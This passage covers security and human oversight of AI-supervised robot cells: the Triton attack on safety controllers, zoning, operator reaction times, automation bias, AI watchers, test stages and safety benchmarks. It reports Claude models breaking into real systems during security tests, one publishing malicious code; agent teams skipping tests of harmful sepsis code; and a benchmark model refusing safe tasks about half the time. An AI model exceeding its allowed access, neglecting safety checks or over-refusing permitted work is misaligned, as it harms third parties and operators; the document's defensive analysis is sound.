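In the best-known attack on safety equipment, which needed no AI, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017 and reached its safety instrumented system, a set of separate controllers that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the office network through the operational network to these controllers. They then installed malicious software on the controllers, now known as Triton, which gave them complete remote control. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

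The plant escaped harm because bugs in Triton led several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down, as designed. Investigators then found the malware. Without those bugs, the attackers could have kept control of the safety system until an emergency.

Two ordinary lapses had helped the attackers. These controllers have a physical key switch that should block program changes during normal running, but someone had left the key in the programming position, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which cites the security company Dragos. The plant had also connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice.

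Staff at the security company FireEye confirmed an intrusion by the same group at another facility (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*).

A similar change to the packaging cell's safety controller could go unnoticed for months. Suppose an attacker adds a delay of 0.2 seconds before the controller cuts the power. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers another 400 mm in that time, so the light curtain, which engineers placed 428 mm from the sealing head, would have to be 828 mm away. Only measuring the stopping time would reveal the change, because the machine would seal trays as usual and the head would still stop when an operator tested the curtain by waving a hand through it.

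The safety channel needs its own protection, because being independent of the agent does not protect it from an attacker who can reprogram the controller from an engineer's laptop.

### Putting the defences in place

The usual framework is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the permitted connections between them. The part on risk assessment, IEC 62443-3-2, requires a plant either to separate safety equipment from everything else or to treat the whole zone containing it as safety-related. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices.

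Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means, and level 3 against attackers with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial equipment. Level 4 protects against attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation, like the group behind Triton. The light curtain's circuit needs a security level as well as a performance level, because the performance level does not measure resistance to attack.

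For the packaging cell, the zones could look like this:

| Zone | Contents | What may enter | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Light curtain, door switch, safety controllers of the machine and the robot | Nothing over the network | Status signals |
| Machine | PLC, operator's screen | Speed requests, "tray loaded" signal | Tray counts, current speed |
| Robot | The robot's computers and cameras | Signed updates | "Tray loaded" signal |
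| Supervisor | Language model and its stored notes | Orders, tray counts | Speed requests |
| Office and suppliers | Order list, purchasing, update servers | Jam counts | Orders, updates |

A team can then build the defences in this order:

1. **List every way in.** The list should cover network sockets, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, USB ports, suppliers' remote access, and every document or label that an agent reads. The entries people forget are often temporary ones, such as the laptop that a technician connects twice a year.

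2. **Separate the networks.** A firewall at each boundary passes only the messages in the table and blocks the rest. If an attacker takes over the supervisor, the worst they can send to the machine is a speed request, which the PLC checks. One-way links are stronger where data only has to go out, as CISA and its partners recommend for plant data.

3. **Give each agent its own identity.** The supervisor and the robot should have different keys, and neither should use an operator's login. The plant can then withdraw the robot's key without stopping the supervisor, and its logs show which of them sent a command. Each key should permit only what that agent needs, like the tiers in the mirror-making machine.

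4. **Accept only signed updates.** The supplier adds a digital signature to each update, and the robot refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops an attacker who alters a file on its way to the plant. It doesn't stop one who has broken into the supplier, and a badly trained model can carry a perfectly valid signature. The same rule should apply to skills, shared programs and new versions of the VLA model.

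5. **Cross-check the sensors.** Janosik argues that no single sensor should determine a physical action. If the camera shows clear floor and the lidar reports an obstacle, the robot should slow down or stop. The sensors should work on different principles, because one printed pattern may mislead two cameras but is unlikely to mislead a laser scanner as well. Attackers can exploit this rule to stop production by disturbing one sensor. That is usually better than a collision, but a plant with repeated unexplained stops should consider that someone may be causing them.

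6. **Keep the safety channel out of reach.** No agent should have an account, a cable or a wireless link that can write to it. The FBI recommends an isolated network, locked cabinets, a one-way gateway for any data that other systems need, and an alarm on the operator's screen whenever the key is in the programming position. Computers used to program the safety controllers should never connect to any other network.

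In a small cell, the last step takes the least effort and gives the most protection. The cell's safety controller doesn't need to receive anything from the network, and a technician can make the occasional change on site with a key and a cable. The step is harder on a mobile robot, because all the electronics are in one body and often come from one supplier, who may want remote access to everything.

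### When a fix is urgent but the software is certified

Security specialists want to install a fix the day it comes out, because attackers can also read the notice announcing it, but safety engineers want to keep certified software exactly as it was tested. The PolyScope flaw gave attackers control of a robot arm, but an update to the arm's software could also change how quickly it brakes.

Universal Robots tells customers to update as soon as possible and lists measures for those who can't: putting the robot behind a firewall, switching off the vulnerable service if nothing uses it, and accepting connections only from named computers. These measures suit the first day because they block the attack without changing how the arm moves. The plant then has time to install the update on one robot, measure that robot's stopping time with the heaviest load, test every safety function, and update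 the rest in stages. If attackers are already using the flaw and the plant can't isolate the robot, it should take the robot out of service until the update has passed these tests.

Running the safety functions on their own small controller makes the conflict rarer, because most fixes then apply to the robot's other computers and leave the certified software unchanged. The engineer still has to measure the robot's top speed and braking after the update. Many safety controllers display a checksum, a short code calculated from their settings. Comparing it before and after the update quickly reveals an accidental change, but it does not replace measuring, because an attacker with full control could fake the display.

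Sometimes the flaw is in the certified controller. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers that Triton attacked, released a corrected version in June 2018, ten months after the shutdown that exposed the attack. In March 2022 the FBI warned that older, vulnerable versions were still in use. Replacing a safety controller means stopping the plant and validating the new one, so some owners will put it off for years. Until they replace it, they rely on the isolated network, the locked cabinet and the position of the controller's key switch to protect it.

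If a robot behaves oddly after an update, restoring the previous software also restores the security flaw that the update fixed. The plant should therefore keep the temporary firewall rules in place until the new version has run long enough that nobody expects to roll it back.

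## Giving workers real power to oversee and stop the agent

When firewalls, command gates and sensors fail, many plants count on a worker to notice the problem and step in. The phrase "human in the loop" covers three jobs. In the packaging cell, the operator might approve a new sealing temperature before the machine uses it, watch the robot load trays and correct its mistakes, or press the emergency stop when an arm swings towards a colleague. Whether this makes the cell safer depends on how quickly the machine can hurt someone and whether the operator is still paying attention.

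### Stopping in an emergency

In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) measured how quickly people press a stop button when a robot beside them suddenly moves. In the main experiment, nine participants aged 64 to 75 and four in their early twenties held the button in one hand. In some trials they also read numbers aloud or did simple sums. In an earlier trial with a smaller robot, some participants had to reach for the button.

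The right-hand column shows how far the packaging robot's arm would travel in each case, at 1.0 m/s and with a braking distance of 0.15 m.

| Who or what stops the robot | Average time | Distance the arm travels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety channel in the packaging cell | 0.10 s | 0.25 m |
| Young person with a hand on the robot and nothing else to do | 0.20 s | 0.35 m |
| Older person with a hand on the robot, doing sums | 0.44 s | 0.59 m |
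| Person reading, with a hand on the robot but away from the button | 0.92 s | 1.07 m |

A worker standing 0.5 m from the arm has 0.35 seconds to press the button. The attentive young participants would usually have pressed it in time, but the older ones doing sums usually would not. Participants reacted faster to touch than to sight, because a moving robot pushes the hand resting on it even when the person is distracted. After allowing for variation between trials, Fukaya estimated that an older person busy with another task might need up to 0.86 seconds, and concluded that relying on human ability alone is dangerous.

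Workers would probably react more slowly in practice. The participants knew the robot was about to move, and any movement was the signal to press. An arm run by a VLA model moves all day, so a worker first has to realise that a particular movement is wrong.

The design of an emergency stop button matters less than how long a worker takes to notice a problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested two sizes of button in ten positions on the handheld controller that technicians use to program a robot. Moving the hand to the button took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds. A one-inch button was faster to reach than a half-inch one in every position, and the best position was on the front of the controller, beside the other keys. For a robot arm moving at 1.0 m/s, the fastest design reduces travel by about 6 cm compared with the slowest,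 which is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing.

Slowing the robot helps more. In a pilot experiment with nine men, *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) found that the distance a robot moved before someone stopped it rose in proportion to its speed.

### Watching and taking over

A person who watches a robot has to judge what it is trying to do. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) asked 33 people to give instructions to a two-armed robot run by a language model and say "stop" if it made a mistake. The researchers had secretly programmed it to pick up the wrong object in some trials and choose the wrong plate in others. People stopped the robot an average of 5.5 seconds after the action began when it took the wrong object, and 15.8 seconds after when it chose the wrong plate. Both figures include the time before the robot did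 anything wrong, so they don't measure reaction time alone.

In half the trials, the robot's screen eyes also showed a small picture of whatever it was attending to. This reduced the averages to 4.7 and 14.6 seconds. The eyes turned to the wrong plate well before the arm moved there, and a few people used that to stop the robot about ten seconds earlier. Most seemed to notice but waited for the arm's movement to confirm the mistake. Waiting is reasonable when the robot is handling a ketchup bottle, but with a heavy or sharp object, that movement may injure someone.

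The spoken "stop" command was also no substitute for an emergency stop, because the robot put down whatever it was holding before it halted. The command is suitable when the robot has the wrong plate, but not when someone's hand is trapped.

Taking over the controls takes longer still. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) recorded 3 to 10 seconds between stopping an industrial bolting robot and having effective manual control. At 20 cycles a minute, the sealing head would come down one to three times in that period. With the bolting robot, operators finished the job manually in 19 of 20 attempts. In the other, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice.

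People also differ in when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to wait for an obvious sign, such as the robot standing still, while experienced operators gave it time to recover on its own. One participant let a robot stuck against a wall keep trying for 10 to 20 seconds. In a factory, waiting like this could be dangerous, because what looks like a wall from the operator's position could be a colleague.

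Reaching in to correct the robot can be worse than doing nothing. *HRIBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that work with people, found that learned models frequently continued with their original plan after a person disrupted it, and brought the robot unsafely close to the person. A worker who pulls a crooked tray out of the gripper should not assume that the arm will pause.

A plant can have the robot alert a person when it needs help, instead of having someone watch it all the time. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system that calls a person when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot is likely to fail. Ten participants supervised simulated robots while playing a memory game, and both the robots and the people performed better than with the next-best methods. But the system predicts whether the task will fail, not whether someone will be injured, so the survey treats human takeover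 as an addition to physical safeguards.

A human in the loop makes a system safe only when hazards develop slowly. An attentive operator usually has time to notice and correct a sealing temperature that is too high. When an arm moves at a metre per second, the operator can back up the safety channel but can't replace it.

### Why people stop checking

Requiring approval beforehand avoids the problem of speed, since nothing moves until the operator agrees, but it is hard to get the operator to keep checking. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five.

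People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3 and so missed about twice as many (1.7 instead of 0.8). Both groups used the mouse to uncover almost all of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the second group looked at the boards less attentively. If so, a log showing that an operator opened a proposal and scrolled to the end is poor evidence that the operator checked it.

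The finding fits a larger literature on automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Requiring one tap to accept a proposal but a six-field form to reject it will therefore influence the decision, so a plant should make rejecting as quick as accepting.

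Telling people about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review showing that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone does not prevent it. It also cites an experiment in which explanations from an AI made people accept its recommendations more often, correct or not.

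One remedy is to have operators decide before they see the proposal. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had to commit to their own position before consulting an AI later reasoned without it as well as people who had never used it, while people told to adopt its output did worse. The study covered a single writing session, so the result may not apply to factory work, but the remedy would be easy to try. When the film changes, the operator could enter a sealing temperature from the supplier's data sheet before the screen shows the supervisor's proposal.

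People who rarely do a job also get worse at it over months. Bainbridge (1983) reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Good measurements of this in factories are scarce, and the closest come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients might explain part of the fall.

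Automation can still help people. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that automated aids improved performance and reduced workload in experiments on a supervisory control task. The drawback appears when the automation fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people with more automation took longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed in simulated air traffic control. In the packaging cell, the operator could set the machine's speed by hand for one shift a week, so that somebody still knows how to do it when the supervisor is down.

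### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Plants often give the person who watches a machine an alarm that sounds when software detects a hazard. Suppose a hazard is present in one minute out of 10,000, the software detects 99 percent of hazards, and it raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the safe minutes. In 10,000 minutes, it raises 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

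0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) = 0.0098, or about 1 percent.

Ten thousand minutes is about 21 eight-hour shifts, or roughly a month of work. The operator hears nearly five alarms a shift, and on average one a month is real. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 99 times out of 100, and will seem to get more done than a colleague who walks over to check each one.

| Hazards detected | False alarms in safe minutes | Alarms per shift | Share of alarms that are real |
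|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 4.8 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 4.8 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 50% |

Even perfect detection would barely change the result, because nearly all the alarms come from the safe minutes. A buyer should therefore ask about false alarms as well as detection. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false positives with how often real events happen, and warn that mistaken alarms distract people and can cause further errors.

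No alarm rate will keep an operator fully alert, and an alarm that rarely sounds can make operators less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research finding that people monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. In one study, they caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

A better design relies less on the operator's attention. Suppose the cell has two detectors with the figures in the table's first row, and their errors are independent. The robot could slow down automatically whenever either detector reports a hazard, which would happen about ten times a shift. The alarm would sound only when both report one. About half of those alarms would be real. The alarm would miss 2 percent of hazards instead of 1 percent, but the robot would already have slowed down for nearly all of those.

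### Making oversight work

A display should show facts that a worker can check by looking around the room. The robot could project its next destination onto the floor, and a screen could show where it has detected people. If an operator crouching behind the tray cart is missing from the screen, a colleague can see the error at once. A sentence explaining why the robot chose a path is less useful and may only make people more trusting. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt to workers, makes a similar point when it contrasts a list of the variables that drove a decision with an instruction, such as lowering the bench to a stated height.

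Workers should have the stop button where their hands already are, and they should practise using it. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers performing with robot arms while a separate person held a red stop button for each robot. One operator stopped a robot, but she hesitated first because the dancer was enjoying the performance, and afterwards she was not sure she had pressed the button properly. Factory workers have stronger reasons to hesitate if a stop loses five minutes of production and the team's bonus depends on output.

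Workers who are allowed to stop the robot therefore also need protection from being penalized for it. The plant can state in writing that anyone may stop the robot, including cleaners and agency workers, and that an unnecessary stop never counts against them. It should also leave stops out of the output figures used to judge a team. But only a trained person who has checked that the cell is empty should be able to restart the robot, since several of the deaths described earlier happened when somebody restarted a machine with a colleague inside.

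Many disagreements are not emergencies. The operator may think that 18 cycles a minute is too fast just after a jam, while the supervisor wants 18 to finish an order. The operator should be able to hold the machine at 12, and the PLC should reject anything higher until the shift leader decides. The slower speed is a sensible default here because it is safer. In a chemical plant, holding a setting may be more dangerous than changing it, so engineers have to choose the default for each command in advance. Pereira and colleagues note that telling operators how uncertain a system is does not help if they lack the authority to act on that information.

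Operators probably need practice with bad advice as well as with missing alarms. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process plant with an automatic alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced the system missing faults during training, and the others only heard that it might. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Once a month, with the machine disconnected, a trainer could have the supervisor propose a sealing temperature that is plainly wrong for the film and see whether anyone objects. Fukaya mentions a similar practice in inspection work, where companies mix in defective items to keep inspectors alert.

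Shift changes can undo this oversight. Bainbridge points out that operators make decisions using their knowledge of what the process is currently doing, which someone who has just arrived lacks. A temporary speed increase that was safe with an experienced operator may still be in effect when a new one takes over. The outgoing operator should stand beside the machine with the incoming operator and go through the current settings, anything the supervisor has changed or plans to change, any disabled devices, and any unresolved disagreements. Temporary settings should expire at the end of the shift unless the incoming operator renews them.

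### Using a second AI to watch the first

An AI system may seem better than a person at monitoring an agent because it does not get bored. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments, which compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. The tasks were software development and writing consulting proposals, and none involved machinery.

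In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, but their cost goal made this impossible, so they had to choose a compromise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote the program than when one agent did. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

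The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent did its own part and assumed that another was responsible for the whole. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer of its harmful errors, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. These three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task.

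Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. All the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

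A plant that adds a watching agent to the packaging cell should therefore make it responsible for the whole cell, not just for commenting on the supervisor's decisions. The researchers' safety lead could change anything, but giving an agent that much power over machinery would defeat the limits on its authority. The watching agent could be allowed only to request a slower speed or a stop, or to call a person. It should also use different sensors, and preferably a different model, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake as the supervisor.

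Such a watcher would suit slow problems that people find tedious to look for, such as a jam rate that creeps up over a week. The same arithmetic applies to its alarms as to any others, and it can't replace the safety channel. A named person should also remain responsible for the cell, because an extra watcher gives everyone a reason to assume that someone else is checking. Srinivasan and colleagues found this diffusion of responsibility among agents, and it also happens among people.

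### Consultation and the monitoring of workers

Workers are more likely to use a right to stop the robot if they had a say in how it would work. They also know which jams happen most and which guards people bypass. In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that no Atlas humanoid would enter a plant without an agreement between the union and management, according to the car site ClubAlfa. The union cited the "enormous employment shock" it expected, not injuries.

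The article gives no reply from Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas. It does include arguments that favour employers, namely that automation in car plants has historically created better-paid and more skilled jobs, and that companies which fail to adapt face financial pressure. It also reports that labour lawyers do not expect unions to have a veto, because collective agreements typically let them negotiate how a company introduces technology but not block it. Safety depends on how the robot works, so a right to negotiate that could still be valuable. A union could use it to secure the rule that nobody is penalised for pressing the stop button.

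Monitoring is harder to agree on, because some of it protects the people it records. A robot that slows down near workers needs their positions but not their identities, and it can discard each position within seconds. Pereira and colleagues describe systems that collect far more, such as wearable sensors that record heart rate, sweating and muscle activity, and cameras that calculate how a worker bends and reaches. Supporters want to use this data to adjust tasks before a tired worker makes a mistake or gets hurt.

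There is little evidence that this can be done automatically. One system predicted physical fatigue in 43 factory workers, but such models performed much worse on demographic groups missing from their training data. The survey found no reliable general method for measuring mental workload on the job, and no validated system that uses live readings to change workers' tasks and lets the workers respond. A plant that reassigns people according to a fatigue score would therefore rely on an unproven measurement, which may be least accurate for older workers or women if the developers tested mostly young men.

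Monitoring can also weaken oversight. Pereira and colleagues warn that workers may distrust a system that uses data about their bodies to adjust their tasks without explanation, because they fear for their privacy and their jobs. An operator who suspects that the camera above the cell is also timing breaks has a reason to cover it. Workers may also distrust the logs that engineers need after an accident, because these show who pressed the stop and interrupted production. Before installation, management and workers should agree on what the system records, how long the plant keeps it and who may read it, and rule out using safety data for discipline or pay.

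## Testing before use and watching for change afterwards

Logs record an agent's behavior only once it is running, when people are already working beside it. A plant therefore tests the agent first, in stages that bring it closer to real machinery and people. Each stage costs more per hour than the last, so finding faults early saves money.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What it can reveal in the packaging cell | What it misses |
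|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad arm movements across thousands of tray positions, instructions and lighting conditions | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as glare on real film |
| Real controllers connected to a simulated plant | Late messages, wrong units, a PLC that accepts 25 cycles a minute | Worn brakes, slipping trays, people |
| Empty cell | Real stopping times, jams, camera errors, overheating computers | How the sensors and the robot respond to people |
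| Cell with test dummies | Whether the safety channel stops the arm in time, and how hard the arm can hit | What people do unexpectedly, such as tripping or reaching in to help |
| Limited production | Impatient operators, dirty lenses, confusion at shift changes | Rare failures, and conditions that don't occur during the trial |

An overlooked simulator setting can mislead developers. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested robots that follow spoken or written directions through buildings. Simulators commonly let these robots slide along any obstacle they hit. With that setting, software that prevented likely collisions left the robots' success rate unchanged, so a developer would have seen little reason to add it. When Pham made collisions block the robot instead, the same software raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five agents.

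The number of simulated runs is also a poor measure of coverage. Ten thousand runs that differ only in where the tray lies on the cart mostly test one thing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping test cases by the cause of the danger, so that repeated variants aren't mistaken for broad coverage.

Engineers can connect the real PLC and safety controller to a simulated plant and introduce faults that would be dangerous in the cell. They can cut the network while the robot is carrying a tray, shift the clock on the camera images, or slow the robot's computer as if it had overheated. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often the fallback works after such faults and how long it takes.

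Dummies are mainly useful for testing the safety channel. For this test, engineers should replace the agent with a simple program that drives the arm at the dummy at full speed, because a well-behaved VLA model would keep the arm away and the safety channel would never have to act. Dummies are less useful for testing a learned detector, which may respond differently to a dummy than to a person who crouches or turns.

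Limited production might mean one robot on one shift, with trained operators and a temporary barrier. The team should write down the pass mark for each stage before that stage begins, and add any unexpected behavior to the tests in earlier stages. For example, if a tray slips in the empty cell in a way the simulation never produced, the team should correct the simulation before relying on it for the next version.

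### Disconnecting the test rig

An agent under test can reach real machinery by accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

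In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

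A rig for testing the packaging cell's supervisor could fail in the same way. It contains the same type of PLC as the real cell, runs the same program and may use the same network addresses. Testers also use it to send requests that nobody would send in production, such as 25 cycles a minute, to check that the PLC rejects them. If a technician connects the rig to the plant network to copy a file and forgets to unplug the cable, such a request could go to a machine with an operator beside it.

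The comparison is limited because Claude's task was to break into a computer, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A supervisor that only has to choose a speed has much less reason to try to get out of its test environment. But the forgotten cable is dangerous even if the agent follows its instructions exactly, and disconnecting the rig removes the danger whatever the agent does. Anthropic likewise believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

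The rig should have no cable or wireless link to the plant, and the technician should padlock the power supply of any real motor nearby. Before each session, someone should try to reach a real controller from the rig and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic lists a similar check of every connection, and live monitoring of the logs, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

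Complete isolation isn't always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access. If the packaging cell's language model runs on a supplier's server, the rig needs a connection to it. That connection should reach only the supplier's server, and the rig should still have no route to the plant.

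### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot works for T hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures happen at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of a clean record is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which gives

T = ln(20) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, T is about three million hours.

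| Robots running day and night | Time needed without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342 years |
| 20 | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 125 days |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

The last row looks achievable because it assumes a thousand robots run the same software and do similar work. If the supplier updates the model every 60 days, the fleet collects only 1.44 million hours on each version, enough to rule out rates above about two per million hours. The robots also need to spend those hours near people, because working alone doesn't test whether they would hit someone. But this would expose people to unproven robots for the whole three million hours.

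A trial therefore can't replace the component data behind a performance level, but it can measure how often the safety channel has to stop the robot. With ten stops in 1,000 hours, the true average is probably between one stop every 54 hours and one every 208. That is precise enough to show within weeks whether a new version of the model drives towards people much more often.

### Why 98 percent success says little about injury

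A task success rate counts every tray that ends up in the right place, even if the arm passed close to the operator's face on the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes four outcomes, which the table applies to two hypothetical robots with the same 98 percent success rate.

| Outcome in 1,000 attempts | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded the tray safely | 980 | 900 |
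| Loaded the tray but did something unsafe | 0 | 80 |
| Failed safely | 20 | 15 |
| Failed and did something unsafe | 0 | 5 |

At one tray every 40 seconds, robot B does something unsafe nearly eight times an hour.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps of this kind in existing simulated tests. It left the tasks unchanged and added safety rules, such as keeping contact force below 200 N, not tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, and not pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 mm. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks, yet each broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of its runs. In kitchen tasks, models broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of their successful runs.

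The model with the higher success rate can be the less safe one. GR00T-N1.7's success rate on the tabletop tasks was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA-7B's, but it kept to the rules in 72.0 percent of runs, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B. These figures don't measure injury rates, because the scenes contained no people and many violations would harm nobody. Contacts at 201 N and 500 N both break the force rule, so the researchers also score how far each run exceeds the limits. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but a small trial with a physical arm also found runs that completed the task unsafely.

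The rule violations can also help with training. When the researchers used them to retrain the model π0.5 on one group of tasks, the share of runs that followed every rule rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

### What the safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), one such benchmark, generates hazardous scenes for robot arms and uses them to compare eight VLA models and two other models for robots. Fan and colleagues note that the benchmark counts a run as successful only if the robot completes the task safely, so its scores cannot be compared with ordinary success rates.

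Other benchmarks test judgement instead of movement. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a single image or a sequence of images and asks what the robot should do. The robot can proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In sequences, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a person. To score, the model must choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a workable action. The best overall model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three in 56.1 percent of single images and 61.5 percent of sequences.

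Most of its wrong choices were too cautious. In single images, it went ahead in 4.6 percent of the cases that needed a refusal, a question or precautions, but held back in 49.2 percent of the cases where proceeding was safe. In a factory, that many unnecessary stops would bring operators into the cell all day.

Recognising a hazard did not always lead to a good plan either. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra got the response and the hazard right, its proposed handling still failed 27.1 percent of the time. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes this kind of failure as particularly dangerous in industry, where the margin for error is small.

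*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models that interpret images could monitor a robot for collisions. The models had to detect when the robot was touching something and warn before contact. The best model scored 56 percent on a measure that weights each category equally, and a human expert scored 74 percent. The models made the same kinds of mistake with real recordings. Even the expert's score is far too low for a safety function, which suggests that camera images alone often don't show whether a robot arm will hit something.

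Google DeepMind's series of benchmarks is called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first version partly from hospital injury reports, with 500,000 situations. The latest, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared in July 2026 alongside a new family of robot models, as Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced. It tests a planning model that gives tasks to a VLA model. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it scores:

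- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- withholding tasks that the VLA model is unlikely to manage
- asking a person when an instruction or scene is unclear

The launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate technical report. They do chart results from two related tests, and *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post, reproduces the figures. The new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, scored 97.9 percent for following safety instructions and 93.0 percent for detecting people within a metre. Its predecessor, only a few months older, scored 47.2 and 51.1 percent.

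That is a large improvement, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model halted a real humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. In the packaging cell, a person should have to reset such a stop before work resumes.

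None of these results comes from a robot on a production line, and EmbodiSafety's industrial scenes come from a video generator. A poor score is a good reason to reject a model, but a high score mainly justifies further testing. The plant's own table of dangerous commands is a better source of tests. Each entry can become a pair of scenes that differ in one detail, such as whether a hand is in the opening, much as the answerability audit pairs machine states.

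### When the cell drifts away from its tests

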